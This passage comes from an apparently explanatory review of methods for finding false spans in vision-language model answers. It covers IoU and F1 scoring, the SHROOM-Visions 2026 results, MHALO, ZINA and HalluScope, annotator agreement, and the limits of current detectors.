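As with clean and overall accuracy, partial hallucinations are best measured as a share of the responses with a correct core answer, but here the grader would check the added details against the evidence. PROVE already scores each response for helpfulness and truthfulness, so researchers could select the responses that score 100 percent on helpfulness but lower on truthfulness and have people check them against the photographs. People could also check a sample of the responses that passed, because PROVE's image checker tends to accept false details.

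## Locating the false words inside a response

In span detection, a system receives the image, the question and the response, and marks every stretch of text that the image doesn't support. If the response says "black and white with yellow dots" and only the dots are false, the system should mark only "yellow dots". Many systems also name the type of error. Unlike claim-level checking, span detection works on the original words, so no extraction step can lose or distort a claim.

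Systems mark false added details and wrong core answers the same way, so the marks alone don't identify partial hallucinations. A person or another program has to decide which words form the core answer. If the core is correct and a correctly marked span lies outside it, the response is a partial hallucination.

### Scoring a marking

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). It compares the characters the system marked with the characters people marked:

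IoU = characters that both marked ÷ characters that either marked.

"Yellow dots" has 11 characters, counting the space. If people marked exactly those words, the formula gives these results:

| System's marking | Both | Either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow dots" | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| "with yellow dots" | 11 | 16 | 0.69 |
| "yellow" | 6 | 11 | 0.55 |
| The whole response | 11 | 32 | 0.34 |
| "white" | 0 | 16 | 0 |
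| Nothing | 0 | 11 | 0 |

If neither the people nor the system marks anything, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which researchers usually count as 1.

When a response contains several errors, a long one affects this score more than a short one. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MHALO*, count whole spans instead. A marked span matches a true one if their IoU, measured in tokens, is at least 0.5, and

F1 = 2 × matched spans ÷ (marked spans + true spans).

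In one example, a response lists "a cup, a spoon, and a plate", but "cup" and "plate" are wrong. The detector marks only "a plate". Half of that marking is correct, which is just enough to count as a match, so F1 is 2 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.67.

The tolerance is useful because some errors have no single correct boundary. If a photograph shows a black shirt and white trousers and the model mentions "black pants", either word could be the mistake. When Cai and colleagues rated GPT-4o's markings by hand, this F1 correlated with their ratings at 0.64, compared with 0.36 for the share of tokens labelled correctly. The token measure is too lenient because an average response in their data has 72 tokens and an average false span has three or four, so a system that marks nothing can still label most tokens correctly.

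### SHROOM-Visions 2026

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and results of a span-detection competition that 27 teams entered. The organisers used the 20,000 responses that Mickus and colleagues had collected in English, French, Italian and Chinese, and kept 4,898 of them for the test. Many of the questions are meant to provoke errors, for example by asking about a three-legged cat or assuming something false about the picture, so the responses probably contain more errors than ordinary ones.

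Systems had to give each marked span one of five types:

- Invention: the image doesn't contain the thing described, as with the yellow dots.
- Mischaracterisation: the thing is there but the description is wrong, as when a model calls orange feet red.
- OCR problem: the model misreads text in the image.
- Miscounting: the model gives the wrong number of things.
- Other.

A response can contain more than one type of hallucination. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) gives the example "There are five apples and a banana" for a picture of exactly three apples, where "five" is a miscount and "a banana" is an invention. According to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), mischaracterisations made up 44 percent of the labels in the English training data and inventions 40 percent.

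Three people marked each response, and the organisers turned their marks into probabilities. A character has a probability of 0.33 if one annotator marked it, 0.67 if two did and 1 if all three did. Systems also had to give a probability for every character. Three scores compare the two sets of numbers:

- Correlation is the rank correlation between the system's probabilities and the annotators'.
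- Labelled correlation is calculated separately for each error type and then averaged.
- IoU counts a character as marked if its probability is above 0, so one annotator's mark is enough.

Suppose all three annotators mark "yellow dots" and one of them also includes "with". A system that marks only "yellow dots" then gets a correlation of 0.90 but an IoU of 0.69, because one annotator's marking is enough to add "with" to the reference.

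The table shows the best result on each score, along with the score for marking nothing at all.

| Language | Best correlation | Best labelled correlation | Best IoU | Marking nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

A system that marks nothing gets full credit for every response in which the annotators found no error. This matters most for the responses the organisers sampled at random, which are closest to ordinary model output. On the random Chinese responses, marking nothing gives an IoU of 0.48, and the best system scored only 0.58.

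On the random English responses, the figures are 0.30 and 0.44. If the best English system recognised every error-free response, its average IoU on the responses with errors was 0.21. If it recognised no error-free responses, that average was 0.63. The published score doesn't show where in this range the system falls.

Across all submissions, systems also left 35 percent of the test responses unmarked, while the annotators left only 19 percent unmarked. Systems therefore marked nothing in at least a fifth of the responses that contained an error.

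A system can get part of the score without using the image. The USP team's text-only system reached an IoU of 0.28 in English and 0.38 in Chinese, presumably by learning which kinds of phrase tend to be false.

Vázquez and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between teams. They repeatedly resampled the test responses and recalculated the ranking. The English winner, TÜRKSAT, ranked between first and tenth in 95 percent of these samples.

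However, the published intervals look too wide. The English score for marking nothing is a simple proportion of 1,201 responses, so its margin of error should be about ±2 percentage points. The published interval for its correlation score runs from 3 to 30 percent, a width more typical of a sample of a few dozen responses. The ranking may be more reliable than you would expect from these intervals, though TÜRKSAT led the second team by only 0.008 on labelled correlation.

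### How closely people agree on the boundaries

People who agree that a response is wrong may still mark different words. In the French response about the black sheep, one annotator marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer stretches and the third marked everything. All three called the error an invention, yet the IoU between pairs of annotators, calculated from their published marks, is only 0.54 to 0.66. One response can't establish a typical figure, but it shows that annotators can agree about what is wrong and still have an IoU of about 0.6.

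Across the whole collection, Mickus and colleagues found that annotators agreed most on false answers people had written on purpose and least on randomly sampled model responses. Agreement was also lower in French than in Chinese. Annotators also often disagreed about exact boundaries in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), a text-only study, so the researchers gave detectors partial credit for overlapping spans.

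Agreement was higher in other published checks, but the task was easier. Three of the MHALO researchers reviewed existing labels for 200 responses, and a majority approved 95 percent of them. A reviewer can accept any reasonable boundary, even one they would have drawn differently.

### MHALO and ZINA

MHALO contains 2,155 responses, with errors sorted into 12 types. Half concern what is visible, such as objects, colours, text and positions, and the rest concern reasoning, such as faulty logic, wrong calculations and misunderstood questions. About 1,000 responses contain errors that models made on their own and people then marked. For another 1,000 or so, the researchers altered solutions to mathematical problems to create errors.

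GPT-4o was the best general model in the original tests, with an F1 of 40.6 percent. HALODET-4B, a small detector that Cai and colleagues trained for the task, scored 53.8 percent. Both were poor at recognising responses without errors, so they will often mark true details as false. HALODET-4B's F1 for recognising these responses was 39 percent, and the best general model's was about 30 percent.

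*ZINA* (2025) describes a system that marks false spans and rewrites them. It scored 45.2 percent for detection on the VisionHall dataset, 15.8 points more than the models it was compared with. HALODET-4B scored higher, but on a different dataset, so the scores can't be used to tell which detector is better.

ZINA's rewrites scored 19 points higher than those of the other models on a measure of similarity in wording, but led by less than 0.4 points on two scores that rate how well a whole text matches an image. Correcting a few words apparently has little effect on image-matching scores, so they are unlikely to detect the yellow dots either.

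### Inserting false phrases into correct answers

Marking errors by hand is slow, so Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, used another model to produce training examples:

1. Qwen3-VL-8B writes a fairly long answer to a question about an image.
2. If the answer agrees with the reference answer, Gemini 3 Pro changes it to include false phrases and tags each one with its type.
3. If the answer is wrong, Gemini 3 Pro tags the errors already in it.
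4. A language model removes examples that read badly or contain implausible errors.

For the black and white bird, the second step could add "with yellow dots" to a correct answer, producing a partial hallucination whose location is already known. But the changes can also affect the core answer, so not every example made this way is a partial hallucination. Inserted errors account for 46.5 percent of the 27,666 training examples.

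Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve the detector. The detection part of the reward multiplies the overlap with the true spans by a factor that depends on their number. If there are *m* true spans and the detector marks *n*, the factor is

exp(−(*n* − *m*)² ÷ *m*).

When there is one true span, marking two spans lowers the factor from 1 to 0.37, and marking three lowers it to 0.02. The detector therefore can't raise its reward by marking everything that might be false, the way a model can raise its recall score by listing several guesses.

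The table shows F1 scores, in percent, on four parts of MHALO. Jin and colleagues changed the scoring slightly and left out a small part of the benchmark, so these averages aren't comparable with the original 53.8 percent.

| Model | RLHF-V (unprompted errors) | M-HalDetect (unprompted errors) | Geo170K (inserted errors) | MathV360K (inserted errors) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope-8B | 43.7 | 45.3 | 67.1 | 74.3 | 57.6 |
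| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 | 36.5 | 48.6 | 66.1 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.7 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 49.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.6 | 13.7 | 24.5 | 48.9 | 30.4 |

HalluScope-8B, which was trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, has the best average by 9 points. On RLHF-V, though, it is only 0.4 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, a general model without this training. Stronger general models have appeared since.

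### Are inserted errors like real ones?

HalluScope-8B averages about 71 percent on the inserted errors and 44 percent on the unprompted ones. Inserted errors could be easier to find, or the gap could come from the subject matter, since the inserted errors are all in mathematical solutions and the unprompted ones mostly concern photographs. A wrong step in a calculation may stand out more than a wrong colour.

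SHROOM-Visions allows a fairer comparison because its test includes false answers that people wrote for the same kinds of image and question. TÜRKSAT's IoU in English was 0.55 on these answers and 0.44 on randomly sampled model responses. The real gap is probably larger, since a system that marks nothing scores 0.30 on the random responses and 0.01 on the human-written ones.

Mickus and colleagues found a similar difference with Gemma 3 as the judge. Its label matched at least one annotator's for 66 percent of the human-written answers, but for only 46 to 57 percent of the model responses, depending on the model. The mix of error types also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

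Errors written on purpose therefore seem easier to detect. They can still be useful for comparing detectors, because the English systems ranked in a similar order on both kinds of response (a rank correlation of 0.83 for IoU). But a detector's score on deliberate errors probably overstates how well it will find real ones.

The number of errors may matter too. HalluScope's training examples contain 5.1 marked spans on average, whereas a short answer with a partial hallucination may contain just one. A detector trained on such examples could learn to mark too many errors. Researchers could measure the effect of these differences by training one copy of a detector on inserted errors and another on unprompted errors, using the same kinds of image and question, and testing both on new, unaltered responses.

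### Partly wrong answers are harder to detect

*Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) directly compared partly wrong answers with wholly wrong ones in a text-only experiment. It used more than 100 questions about a company's staff handbook, each with a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. In one example, the handbook gives opening hours of 9 to 5, every day. The partly correct answer gives the right hours but adds that the shop opens only from Monday to Friday.

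Every method separated correct answers from wrong ones well, with an F1 of at least 0.89. The best F1 for separating correct answers from partly correct ones was 0.81. Labeling every answer correct would give 0.67, so the methods achieved much less on this task than the raw score suggests. Cheung chose the cutoffs that gave the highest F1 on the same data, which may have inflated all the results.

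The best method split each answer into sentences and had two small language models check each sentence against the handbook. It combined the scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. If two true sentences score 0.9 each and a false one scores 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.63 but their harmonic mean is 0.25. This method scored 6.6 percent higher than having one small model judge the whole answer.

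Sentences can still be too large a unit. In the opening-hours example, the correct hours and the wrong days are in the same sentence, and the yellow dots are in the same phrase as the correct colours.

### What the location adds

A single score for a response doesn't show a reader where the error is. *SpanUQ* (2026) makes the same point about detectors for text. A detector that scores only the whole response gives the same score to the true and false parts, so even a perfect one can't rank one part above another. If the false words were marked, an app could highlight "yellow dots" or delete them and keep the correct answer.

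Classifying false details by type shows what needs fixing. If most of a model's false details are misread labels, sharper images might help, but they would do little for details that the model habitually adds. However, annotators often confuse inventions with mischaracterisations, so small differences between their counts mean little.

Marked errors can also help a model correct itself. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B four rounds of feedback on its answers:

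| Feedback | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 68.8% |
| A general warning that the answer may be wrong | 76.8% |
| False spans marked | 77.6% |
| False spans marked, with types | 79.4% |
| Spans, types and explanations | 81.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the general warning, and marking the location added less than a point. But this test measured whether the final answer was correct, so we can learn little from it about added details.

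In a separate, more relevant test on image descriptions, full feedback reduced the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions that contained a hallucination only from 54.2 to 52.9 percent, while the general warning raised it to 64.4 percent. Full feedback helped the older LLaVA-1.5-7B much more, reducing the share from 33.3 to 20.5 percent.

The main drawback of span marking is the annotation work. Mickus and colleagues needed 47 annotators, who each judged about 1,250 responses over a month for about €15 an hour. Each annotator had to inspect the image and choose each span's boundaries and type, which takes more work than deciding whether an answer is right. Span marking also can't show an omission, because there are no words to mark.

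### Why a low detection score matters

An average IoU of 0.5 is hard to interpret. A detector could score 0.5 by marking half of the errors perfectly and missing the rest, or by finding every error but marking twice as much text as it should. The second detector would be much better for counting partial hallucinations. To choose between them, researchers need to know how many faulty responses each detector catches and how many error-free ones it flags.

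As with claim checkers, false alarms can hide real differences between models. Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of partial hallucinations but also flags 15 percent of sound answers. A model that adds a false detail to 10 percent of its correct answers would then get only 13 percent more flags than a model that does so in 5 percent.

As models improve, errors become rarer and a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms. *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting errors in image descriptions, includes a set of AI-generated images. People judged that only 34 percent of sentences matched the image for Stable Diffusion, an older generator, compared with 91 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Image. If the detector from the previous example had the same error rates here, 89 percent of its flags would be right for the older generator and only 28 percent for the newer one.

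The remaining errors may also be subtle. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the only false word is the number "six". HalluScope-8B marks exactly that word, but Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger general model, reports no errors. This is a single example chosen by HalluScope-8B's developers, so it can't show how often strong models miss such errors. But the error resembles those that matter most to users, such as a wrong dose or cooking time.

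For now, these detectors are more useful for selecting responses for people to check than for producing a hallucination rate by themselves.
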